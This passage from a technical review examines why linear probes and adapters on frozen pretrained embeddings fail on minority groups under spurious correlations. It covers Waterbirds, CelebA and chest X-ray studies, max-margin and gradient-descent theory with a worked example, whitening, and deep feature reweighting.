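The probe's 7.9 percent may be misleadingly low, though. An adapter on the same ResNet-50 embeddings reached 60.8 percent, so the embeddings contain enough information to do much better. Zhang and Ré tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 and chose the largest for every dataset, which suggests that the best value may be higher than any they tried. The adapter used the same learning rate, but its formula divides the scores by a temperature of 0.01, which tends to make the gradients much larger. Some of the adapter's lead on ResNet-50 may therefore come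 from the probe being undertrained. On ViT-L/14 the lead is smaller, and on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02 the probe is slightly ahead.

The lowest zero-shot worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50, 6.0 percent, is on Living-17. The introduction to Zhang and Ré's preprint attributes this figure to CelebA, but the preprint's table does not, and the published introduction no longer names a dataset. The low accuracy is partly due to the class sentences. A photograph of a gibbon, for example, has to match a sentence about apes. When Zhang and Ré added the subclass to the sentence, worst-group accuracy rose to 30.0 percent with ResNet-50, and from 4.0 to 48.0 percent with ViT-L/14. Better wording could therefore achieve about half of the probe's 80-point gain with ViT-L/14, so that gain is weak evidence that a probe resists shortcuts.

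### Imbalance, type of shift and distance

Zhang and Ré relate the mixed results to how unbalanced the groups are, the type of group shift, and the choice of head. They add that a classifier does badly on a group when the backbone places that group far from the others in its class, and that ERM does not always bring the groups together.

Imbalance alone does not predict which datasets gain. Within a class, the larger group outnumbers the smaller by 19 to 1 in Waterbirds, 16 to 1 in CelebA and 9 to 1 in CIFAR-10.02. Yet adapters helped on Waterbirds and hurt on CelebA. If the subclasses added to Living-17 really have only about 65 training images each, that dataset is about as unbalanced as CelebA, although it is meant to be balanced. Trained heads gained more on Living-17 than on any other dataset.

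Better evidence that imbalance matters comes from a comparison that keeps everything else the same. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained linear probes on two versions of Waterbirds, one in which 95 percent of the birds have the matching background and one in which all of them do. They tested both on the same balanced mixture. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy was 61.6 percent in the first case and 24.5 percent in the second. With SigLIP 2, it was 67.4 and 21.9 percent. Zero-shot classification, which doesn't use the training set, scored about 51 percent with both backbones. The probe therefore did better than zero-shot classification at 95 percent and much worse at 100 percent, when there were no training photographs from which it could learn that the bird matters and the background doesn't.

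The type of shift matches the results in the table somewhat better. All five losses occur on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets with a spurious feature, and all eight comparisons on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02 are gains. But Waterbirds and CelebA mostly gave opposite results, and four datasets are too few to show whether the type of shift explains the gains and losses.

Of these factors, only distance could explain why the probe helps on Waterbirds with some backbones and hurts with others, since the training data are identical. Zhang and Ré measured the average cosine similarity and Euclidean distance between embeddings from different groups of the same class. Across CLIP models, worst-group accuracy tended to be higher when the similarity was higher and the distance was shorter. On CelebA, the ERM adapter often failed to bring the groups together.

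This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because it includes embeddings that the adapter has already transformed. An adapter that classifies two groups correctly has probably moved both towards the same class embedding, so part of the correlation follows from how the adapter works. A stronger test would be to predict which groups will gain from the frozen embeddings alone. The explanation did lead to a useful fix, contrastive adapting, which pulls distant examples of the same class together during training.

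The list also omits the zero-shot starting accuracy. The ResNet-50 adapter ended at 36.1 percent on CelebA, a loss of 38 points. On Waterbirds, the same result would have counted as no change, because zero-shot classification started at 36.6 percent. The adapter looks harmful on CelebA partly because zero-shot classification was unusually accurate there for the worst group.

### How solid is the zero-shot baseline?

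That starting point varies a lot between studies. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, used a large CLIP vision transformer with standard class sentences and got a zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 59.4 percent on Waterbirds. Zhang and Ré got 25.7 percent with ViT-L/14, after choosing their sentences on validation data. The trained linear heads were much closer, at 70.7 and 65.9 percent. The head's gain over zero-shot was therefore 11 points in the first study and 40 in the second, mostly because the zero-shot accuracies differed.

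On CelebA, Setlur and colleagues also found that the ERM head lowered worst-group accuracy, from 77.7 to 54.8 percent, while raising average accuracy from 81.1 to 95.0 percent. They describe the task as predicting gender with hair color as the spurious feature, the reverse of the usual setup. This may be a slip, but it makes the size of the drop hard to compare with other CelebA results.

Zero-shot classification beat the ERM head by 23 points on CelebA and 9 on MultiNLI, but lost by 11 on Waterbirds and 2 on CivilComments. Setlur and colleagues conclude that zero-shot and few-shot classification do no better than ERM under spurious correlations, which is too strong for zero-shot classification given these results. The two text comparisons also mix models. The zero-shot predictions came from Meta's language model Llama 2, while the heads used embeddings from RoBERTa, a smaller text model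 that Setlur and colleagues had first fine-tuned on the task. These comparisons can't show the effect of adding a head to an off-the-shelf backbone.

The claim is better supported for few-shot prompting, in which the user puts labeled examples in the language model's prompt and trains nothing. Compared with zero-shot prompting, using 128 examples raised average accuracy, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed on CivilComments and fell on MultiNLI.

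Setlur and colleagues tested whether larger models solve the problem, comparing CLIP models from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 and language models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. As model size and pretraining data grew, the zero-shot robustness gap stayed the same or widened. But a linear probe trained with group labels to minimize the worst group's loss improved with scale, on both average and worst-group accuracy. The larger models' embeddings therefore let a linear head classify all groups better, although zero-shot classification didn't benefit.

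They did not chart how an ordinary ERM probe's performance changes with scale. In Zhang and Ré's results, the probe did better with ViT-L/14 than with ResNet-50 on all four datasets, but the two backbones differ in architecture as well as size.

Zero-shot classification predicted the spurious feature far more accurately than the label. CLIP identified the background in Waterbirds with a worst-group accuracy of 90.6 percent, and its worst-group accuracy for the spurious feature was between 87 and 95 percent on the other three datasets. Setlur and colleagues used these predictions in place of group labels to train a more robust head, which reached 91.1 percent on Waterbirds.

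They explain the contrast with a simplified model of pretraining. Each image contains a noisy core feature, a clean spurious feature and random noise, and each caption describes either the label or the spurious feature. If the two features usually go together in the pretraining data, images captioned "waterbird" and images captioned "water" come from nearly the same distribution, so the text encoder learns the same embedding for both captions. The image encoder puts more weight on the cleaner feature, the background. When bird and background disagree, the zero-shot classifier predicts according to the background, and if the core feature is noisy enough, it does worse than chance on those images, even with unlimited pretraining data. Real captions vary far more, and real zero-shot results on Waterbirds are not always below chance. Still, the model shows how a classifier can rely on the same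 shortcut without being trained on the task's training set.

### Newer backbones

Recent measurements of plain probes mostly repeat the contrast between Waterbirds and CelebA. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained heads on several frozen backbones, including a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels and DINOv2, which has no zero-shot classifier because Meta pretrained it on images without labels or text. Zaazou and Thomas added a second task, telling women from men in composite images. In 95 percent of the training examples, the background is stereotyped, such as a kitchen for women or a construction site for men.

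| Source | Backbone | Task | Zero-shot, worst group | Linear probe, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L | Waterbirds | 59.4 | 70.7 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 51.3 | 61.6 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 | Waterbirds | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Octadion and colleagues | DINOv2 | Waterbirds | none | 84 |
| Setlur and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L | CelebA | 77.7 | 54.8 |
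| Octadion and colleagues | DINOv2 | CelebA | none | 20.3 |
| Octadion and colleagues | ImageNet ViT-B/16 | CelebA | none | 26.3 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP ViT-B/16 | women or men | 48.3 | 23.4 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 | women or men | 64.2 | 32.3 |

DINOv2 has both the best and the worst probe in this table, so a good result on one task doesn't mean a backbone is robust in general. A head trained with group labels on the same DINOv2 embeddings reached 84.6 percent on CelebA, so the worst probe's low score isn't due to information missing from the embeddings.

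On the task with women and men, the probe's average accuracy with CLIP was 57.3 percent, compared with 71.4 percent for zero-shot classification. Zaazou and Thomas test on equal numbers from each group, so failures on one group show up in the average. Octadion and colleagues show the same thing with faces by resampling CelebA so that blond men made up almost half of the test set. An ERM head on CLIP embeddings classified 67.7 percent of that set correctly.

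The uncertainty estimates of such a head are also unreliable for the worst group. Octadion and colleagues used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels large enough that it should contain the correct one in, say, 90 percent of cases. With a CLIP head on Waterbirds, the sets contained the correct label for 89 percent of all photographs but only 51 percent of those showing waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised worst-group coverage to 85 percent without retraining, but made the sets larger and so less informative.

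Better pretraining has not closed the accuracy gap between typical and atypical scenes. *Stranger Things* reports that a linear probe loses 23.9 points in atypical scenes on DINOv3, compared with 21.5 on DINOv2 and 19.3 on the first DINO model. Probes on newer models do not necessarily get more atypical scenes wrong, because the gap also widens when accuracy on typical scenes rises.

Probes are hard to compare across studies because the studies prepare embeddings differently. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) compared whitening, standardizing and no preprocessing, mainly on backbones that had been fine-tuned and then frozen. Whitening removes correlations between coordinates and gives each the same variance. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher than with no preprocessing and 23.6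 points higher than with standardizing each coordinate separately, which makes standardizing about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Octadion and colleagues standardize their embeddings, so their probes might have done better without that step, although nobody has shown this for DINOv2.

Later results support two of the 2022 findings. Zero-shot classification still leaves large robustness gaps, including with SigLIP 2, and on CelebA an ERM probe can still raise average accuracy while failing the worst group. The drop below zero-shot classification on Waterbirds now looks specific to the ResNet-50 probe, since every later CLIP or SigLIP 2 probe in the table improved on zero-shot there. The advantage of adapters over probes is less certain, because it was largest on ResNet-50 and none of these newer image studies repeats the comparison with an ERM adapter.

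### Chest X-rays

Groups in medical data are often types of patients, but a shortcut can also come from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Setlur and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to mark which of 2,400 chest X-rays showed a drain. An ERM head on embeddings from MedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images, then had an average accuracy of 76.1 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 51.8 percent. The worst group was not the smallest, so rare patients do not always fare worst. GPT-4V's marks also contain errors, so some images may be in the wrong group.

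Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared three heads on RAD-DINO, a frozen backbone pretrained on chest X-rays: a linear head, a small nonlinear network, and a head with 37.8 million weights that combined features from four layers of the backbone. They trained the heads on about 332,000 images to detect eight findings, and balanced the test set so that each group had the same share of sick patients.

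The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. The small network beat the linear head on all eight findings, by 0.011 to 0.033, and the largest head beat both. For pneumonia, the linear head scored 0.791, the small network 0.812 and the largest head 0.855.

Larger, more flexible heads reliably improved overall performance but only sometimes reduced differences between patient groups, much like the adapters on natural images. These differences were most extreme with the linear head, especially by race and imaging view. The largest head reduced some of these extremes but widened other gaps, such as the one between views for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). Overall, only the gaps between views tended to narrow as the heads got larger.

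How strongly a head's features encode race did not predict the size of the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues tried a version of the largest head that used only early layers. Race was harder to predict from its features than from any other head's, yet it had some of the largest gaps between groups.

AUROC can miss underdiagnosis, a common harm, because it measures ranking rather than decisions at a particular threshold. A head can rank patients equally well in two age groups and still classify more sick patients as healthy in one of them. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured underdiagnosis with heads on RAD-DINO, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. Removing linearly decodable information about sex, race and age from the embeddings reduced the underdiagnosis gaps between age groups. So demographic information in frozen embeddings can contribute to unequal errors,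 even though Gupta and colleagues found that its strength doesn't predict where the gaps will be. Neither study compares patients from different hospitals, where differences in scanners and procedures could add other shortcuts.

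## Why does a probe learn the shortcut when the right feature is available?

As the DINOv2 results on CelebA showed, an ordinary probe can do badly on the worst group even when the embeddings contain the core feature. This is partly because an embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so many different weight vectors can classify the whole training set correctly. Their training losses are nearly the same, and training tends towards the one with the smallest weights. A feature that varies a lot across the embeddings needs only a small weight to have a large effect. If the background varies more than the bird does, relying on the background takes smaller weights overall, even including those needed to memorize the few photographs where it misleads.

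### Which weights does training find?

Write the two labels as $y_n = 1$ and $y_n = -1$, and let $w$ be the difference between the probe's two columns of class weights. The *margin* of training example $n$ is $y_n w^\top u_n$. It is positive if the probe classifies the example correctly, and it grows with the probe's confidence. The data are *linearly separable* if some $w$ gives every training example a positive margin, and in that case infinitely many do. The *max-margin classifier* is the shortest of those that give every example a margin of at least 1:

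$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n w^\top u_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n$$

Put differently, among all weight vectors of length 1, its direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example with margin $m$ is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. This loss has no term for the length of $w$, but training with it still leads towards the direction of $\hat w$. On separable data the loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making $w$ longer. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by about $e^{-m}$. If two photographs have margins of 5 and 10, the first is weighted about 150 times as heavily as the second. Doubling the length of $w$ makes the margins 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins affect the direction of $w$, and they turn it towards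 the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for its length.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are $\hat w \log t$ plus a remainder that grows much more slowly, so their direction converges to that of $\hat w$. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2003) had shown that logistic regression with a penalty on the size of the weights converges to the same direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. Probes are usually fit in one of these two ways, by gradient descent or by penalized logistic regression.

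Real probes only approximate this limit. The error in direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found that retrained last layers still had not reached the max-margin direction after ten times the usual number of steps. The classes may also overlap, so no $w$ separates them. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) proved that in this case gradient descent follows the max-margin direction of a separable part of the data, shifted by a fixed amount that fits the rest.

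### A worked example

Suppose the embedding of a bird photograph contains a core feature, equal to 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a spurious feature, equal to 5 on water and −5 on land. The core feature predicts the label perfectly, so a probe could use it alone. Each photograph also has distinctive details, such as a branch or reflection, that a probe with enough weights can use to recognize it. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only minority photographs have a private coordinate encoding such details, and that its size is 3.

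The training set contains many birds on the matching background and one waterbird on land. With weights $w_c$, $w_s$ and $w_p$ for the core, spurious and private coordinates, and no constant term, the max-margin conditions are

$$w_c + 5w_s \ge 1 \quad \text{(matching background)}, \qquad w_c - 5w_s + 3w_p \ge 1 \quad \text{(waterbird on land)}$$

Using only the core feature means $w_c = 1$, which gives the weight vector a squared length of 1. Using the background instead means $w_s = 0.2$, which gives every matching photograph a margin of 1 with a squared length of 0.04. The waterbird on land then has a margin of −1, and correcting it takes $w_p = 2/3$, which adds 0.44. The total is 0.48, so the shortcut plus one memorized exception has about half the squared length of the correct rule.

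The shortest solution mixes the two. Both conditions then hold with equality, so $w_c = 1 - 5w_s$ and $w_p = \tfrac{10}{3} w_s$. With $m$ minority photographs, each with its own private coordinate, the squared length is

$$(1 - 5w_s)^2 + w_s^2 + \tfrac{100}{9}\, m\, w_s^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_s = \frac{5}{26 + \tfrac{100}{9} m}$$

For $m = 1$ this gives $w_s \approx 0.135$, $w_c \approx 0.326$ and $w_p \approx 0.449$. When a bird is on the matching background, the bird contributes 0.33 of the margin and the background contributes 0.67. The training photograph of a waterbird on land also has a margin of 1, because its private coordinate contributes 1.35. A new waterbird on land has no such coordinate, so its margin is 0.326 − 0.674 ≈ −0.35, and the probe classifies it as a landbird. The probe therefore classifies every training photograph correctly and every new minority photograph incorrectly.

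| Minority training photographs | Spurious feature | Squared length, core only | Squared length, shortcut plus memorizing | Core share of margin | Spurious share | Margin of a new minority photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.96 | −0.92 |
| 1 | ±5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.35 |
| 3 | ±5 | 1 | 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1 | ±1 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 0.41 | +0.18 |

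With three minority photographs, memorizing them takes a larger weight norm than using the core feature, and the probe classifies new minority photographs correctly, though by a narrow margin. With only one minority photograph, shrinking the spurious feature to ±1 has about the same effect. Without any, the probe relies almost entirely on the background. This fits the sharp drop that Zaazou and Thomas found on the version of Waterbirds without mismatched training photographs.

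The number of matching photographs does not appear in the formula because these photographs are identical in this example, so a thousand of them impose the same condition as one. Counting the minority photograph ten times in the loss would not change the solution either.

### From noisy core features to perfect ones

The argument about memorizing comes from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a follow-up to the paper that introduced Waterbirds. In one experiment, they passed the Waterbirds photographs through a frozen, off-the-shelf ResNet-18, expanded the embeddings into between 1 and 10,000 random nonlinear features, and fitted a logistic regression head with extra weight on the smaller groups. With 90 features, the head misclassified 17.7 percent of its worst training group and had a worst-group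 test accuracy of 73.4 percent. Heads with enough features to fit every training photograph had a worst-group test accuracy of at most 57.6 percent, although their average accuracy was better.

Sagawa and colleagues' theory assumes that the core feature is noisy. A classifier that uses only the core feature then has to memorize the examples that noise has pushed to the wrong side, which are a fixed fraction of all $n$ training examples. A classifier that uses a cleaner spurious feature has to memorize only the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. The squared length of the weight vector is at least proportional to $n$ in the first case and at most a constant plus a term proportional to $n_{\min}$ in the second, so the shortcut gives the shorter solution when the minority is small enough. In simulations, increasing model size no longer hurt the worst group when they either balanced the groups or removed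 the signal from the spurious feature.

They also proved that the max-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong under certain conditions. Those conditions are extreme, with at most one minority example in about 2,000, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds, but the simulations showed the same behavior with one minority example in ten. The theory also explains why giving the small groups extra weight didn't fix the problem in the large heads. On separable data, weighted and unweighted training have the same max-margin limit, but removing majority examples changes the conditions and can change the solution.

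When the core feature is noisy, using the background can also improve a probe's predictions on the training distribution, because the background then adds information about the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression, in which some reliance on the spurious feature can lower the error on test data from the same distribution.

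Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) objected in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this does not explain the easy cases. A bird's shape determines whether it is a waterbird, so a classifier shouldn't need the background. If the worked example had no private coordinate, its two conditions would be $w_c + 5w_s \ge 1$ and $w_c - 5w_s \ge 1$, and the shortest solution would be $w_c = 1$, $w_s = 0$. The max-margin classifier ignores a shortcut in such data, however common the shortcut is.

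Their answer is that real core features take more weight to use as the training set grows. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest separating weight vector became longer with every increase in the number of examples, probably because larger samples contain more hard cases. Fitting the small minority with core features therefore takes a much shorter vector than fitting everything. Let $r$ be the length needed for the minority divided by the length needed for the whole dataset, and let the spurious feature be ±1. Then the max-margin weight on the shortcut satisfies

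$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When $r$ is below 1/16, $w_s$ is above one half. Reversing the background then lowers a margin by $2w_s > 1$, which is enough to misclassify any example that had a margin of 1. When the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, $r = 1$ and the shortcut gets no weight. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in length a *geometric skew*. They observed the growth in length but did not derive it, so the explanation depends on an empirical regularity of the datasets they tried.

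They found a second cause that doesn't require reaching the max-margin limit, which matters because real training usually stops far short of it. At the first step of gradient descent, all examples have equal weight, so a shortcut that agrees with the label in a share $p$ of examples and has size $B$ gets an update proportional to $(2p-1)B$. Later steps could remove this weight, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. In the example without private coordinates, with the closely related loss $e^{-m}$, the gradient on the spurious weight reaches zero when the shortcut contributes $\tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the margin of a matching example. For $p = 0.95$, that is about 1.5. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time, so the shortcut's relative importance falls very slowly.

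To isolate this *statistical skew*, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplicates leave the max-margin solution unchanged, but networks trained on the duplicated set still depended more on the shortcut, so a large majority can be harmful even when it adds no new images.

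*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar rule for a linear model trained by gradient descent. The model relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the sizes of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which they agree. With 95 percent agreement, the shortcut has to be only about 11 percent larger than the core feature. In a synthetic-data experiment, the loss on minority examples changed where the rule predicts.

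### Shortcuts without surplus weights

A small probe can still learn the shortcut, although Sagawa and colleagues blamed the problem on models with more weights than training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, more than three times as many as it had weights. Their data have a core feature of ±1 that always agrees with the label, a shortcut of ±10 that agrees 90 percent of the time, and 298 coordinates of random noise. The classifier fitted all of its training data, but even after 50,000 passes it scored below 40 percent on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. It was about 90 percent accurate on new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 percent accurate on the others.

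The noise serves as the private coordinate. In a space of $d$ dimensions, random noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other. Adding one minority example's noise vector to the weights raises that example's margin by about $d$ and moves any other example's margin up or down at random by only about $\sqrt d$. So a classifier can memorize at most a few hundred examples, which is enough for a small minority. Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin solution than the core feature does when the minority is under a tenth of the data, the dimension is large enough relative to the minority's size, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. The classifier then does worse than chance on new minority examples.

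This is closer to the situation of a real probe than the earlier theories, because a probe on Waterbirds typically has fewer weights than there are training photographs. Researchers often attribute shortcuts to a *simplicity bias*, meaning that networks learn simple functions, such as linear ones, before complicated ones. Here scale can explain why the probe learns the shortcut, but simplicity bias can't, because both features are linear and the core feature is more accurate.

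Puli and colleagues proposed training for equal margins instead of large ones. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin. They proved that, in their synthetic data with fewer weights than examples, a classifier with equal margins must ignore the shortcut. They tried four losses that discourage margins from growing past a threshold. With no group labels at all, these losses raised the worst-group accuracy of whole networks from 57.5 percent to between 70 and 77 percent on CelebA, and from 69.1 to between 74 and 79 percent on Waterbirds. These gains support the mechanism, but each figure is an average of only two runs, and the changed loss affected the backbone as well as the last layer.

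The choice of optimizer could also matter. Soudry and colleagues note that their result is specific to gradient descent, and that methods such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, change which solution training favors. However, Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam also tends towards max-margin solutions. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained a two-layer network to classify handwritten digits in images where a colored patch also indicated the answer. The network relied more on the digits when trained with Adam than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. An adapter is also a two-layer network, but the experiment used raw images instead of embeddings from a pretrained model.

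*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same trade-off between a rule and its exceptions from a different line of theory. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the data described with its help. A simple shortcut is a short rule, but its exceptions have to be listed. The theory predicts that a learner switches to a more complex feature once there are enough data that shortening the list saves more than the longer rule adds. Neural networks followed that sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark.

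### Why large directions are cheap

In a real embedding no single coordinate holds the background, so "scale" needs a more general definition. Holstege and colleagues use the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ of the training embeddings. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the embeddings along one of them. Whitening expresses an embedding in these directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If $v_k$ is the probe's weight on whitened coordinate $k$, the squared length of the original weight vector is

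$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

The max-margin classifier minimizes the sum of squared weights. For the same typical effect on the output, a direction with variance 25 needs one-fifth the weight of a direction with variance 1, so it adds 1/25 as much to the sum. The worked example has the same ratio, since a feature of ±5 has a variance of about 25. An ordinary penalty on squared weights, at any strength, adds a multiple of this sum to the loss, so it favors high-variance directions even in a probe that never comes near the max-margin limit.

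To measure the preference in a trained probe, Holstege and colleagues use the Rayleigh quotient

$$\mathrm{rq}(w) = \frac{w^\top \hat\Sigma\, w}{w^\top w}$$

which is the variance of the embeddings along the direction of $w$. It equals the largest eigenvalue if the probe uses only the direction of greatest variance, and it is close to zero if the probe uses only directions in which the embeddings hardly vary. They call a probe simpler when its quotient is higher, which is a different meaning of "simple" from the one that Puli and colleagues rejected.

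A max-margin classifier fitted to whitened embeddings minimizes $\sum_k v_k^2$, so it no longer favors high-variance directions. On centered data, this amounts to minimizing the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more, which pushes the margins towards equality, as Puli and colleagues recommend. One of their four losses, *spectral decoupling*, penalizes the model's squared outputs. For a linear probe, this is exactly equivalent to whitening the embeddings and then applying an ordinary penalty to the weights.

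Whitening nearly eliminated the problem on synthetic data with fewer noise coordinates than examples, where the shortcut was five times as large as the core feature and agreed with it 90 percent of the time. For data with more noise coordinates than examples, Holstege and colleagues derived the limiting weights as the numbers of coordinates and examples both grow. Under their formula, with the noise levels of their simulation, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical margin and the shortcut about 0.02.

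Whitening does not help in every case where a probe memorizes. Apart from any effect of centering, it would leave the result of the worked example unchanged. It shrinks the background coordinate, but it also enlarges the private one, which has very little variance because it is zero on nearly all photographs. Memorizing then requires smaller weights, as does using the core feature. The original solution already gives every training photograph a margin of exactly 1, which is also the optimum after whitening. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that whitening doesn't address the other causes that Nagarajan and colleagues describe.

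Enlarging small directions also causes a practical problem. When the embeddings have about as many dimensions as there are training examples, some estimated eigenvalues are close to zero by chance, and dividing by them turns noise into large coordinates. In the synthetic tests, plain whitening performed poorly in this case and better when there were either more or fewer examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a *shrinkage estimate* of the covariance, which keeps the eigenvectors but corrects each eigenvalue for sampling error. The correction made less difference on the benchmarks. It raised average results slightly but not significantly on Waterbirds and CelebA, and changed almost nothing on MultiNLI, which has far more training examples than dimensions.

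### Whitening on real embeddings

For the main tests, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the text model BERT on MultiNLI. They then froze each backbone and fitted a logistic regression to its embeddings. The loss gave equal weight to the two bird classes, and to the two hair colors. They chose the penalty by validation accuracy averaged over classes, so the method never used group labels.

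Whitening produced the 13.5-point gain on Waterbirds reported earlier and a significant gain on CelebA. The unweighted average of the group accuracies also rose on both, so the worst group did not improve simply at the expense of the others. On MultiNLI the difference was not significant.

The Rayleigh quotients help explain why. Without preprocessing, the probes on all three datasets aligned with the directions of largest variance, and after whitening they aligned with directions of much smaller variance. So whitening made the MultiNLI probe less simple too, but not more robust. The method assumes that simple features are the spurious ones, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may break this assumption. These words may not correspond to a high-variance direction in the embedding, and a classifier may need them to decide whether one sentence follows from another, because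 "not" changes what a sentence means.

Whitening adds less to methods that already correct for the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting fits the head on group-balanced data, and automatic feature reweighting gives more weight to examples that the fine-tuned network gets wrong. Whitening improved both on Waterbirds but not significantly on the other two datasets. NeuronTune removes coordinates that tend to be large when the network makes mistakes, and its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 0.8 points with whitening. Except on Waterbirds, these methods had mostly lowered the Rayleigh quotient already, which left little for whitening to change.

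Whitening can also separate the core feature from a known shortcut. *Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation* (Cho, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses it to remove the linear correlation between target features and bias features. This method requires bias labels, whereas Holstege and colleagues whiten the embedding without knowing the shortcut.

An appendix repeats the main comparison on newer backbones, using three runs each. Results with the original DINO model were similar, except that standardizing each coordinate did about as well as whitening on CelebA. With DeBERTa-v3, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was much higher than with BERT, but whitening again made little difference.

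Holstege and colleagues had also fine-tuned these backbones on the task, so none of their benchmark results come from an off-the-shelf backbone. Fine-tuning on biased data may itself make the shortcut one of the largest directions in the embedding. If so, whitening would have less to correct in an off-the-shelf model, whose largest directions reflect its pretraining data and may have little to do with the bird or the background.

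## How much is repaired by balancing the data the head is trained on?

In the worked example above, the probe misclassified new waterbirds on land with one such bird in its training set, but classified them correctly with three. This suggests repairing the probe by keeping the backbone and changing the mix of examples that the head is trained on. If all groups are equally common, the background agrees with the label in only half of the examples, so it no longer predicts the label. Both formulas given earlier for the effect of a large majority then equal zero.

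### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this repair *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the whole network with ERM on the biased training set. This step uses no group labels.
2. Freeze the backbone, discard the final layer, and compute embeddings for held-out examples whose groups are known. Rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
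3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to this balanced set, with a penalty on the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random draws, ten times in all, and average the weights.

With two classes, step 4 minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top u_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_k |w_k|$$

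The penalty on absolute values, called $\ell_1$ regularization, sets many weights to exactly zero, which matters because the balanced sets are small. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 photographs, so the head is fitted to 532 examples with 2,048 numbers each. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7 to 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.0 to 88.3 percent on CelebA. Averaging three fits also raised it on CelebA, from about 85 percent for a single fit to 88.6 percent.

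To choose $\lambda$, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the head on half of the validation set and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the head on the whole set.

### Had the network learned the core feature?

A new head can help only if the embeddings contain the core feature, and a network that can classify images by their backgrounds might never have learned to recognize the birds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each one on ordinary test photographs and on the same birds against a plain gray background.

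| Training photographs | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
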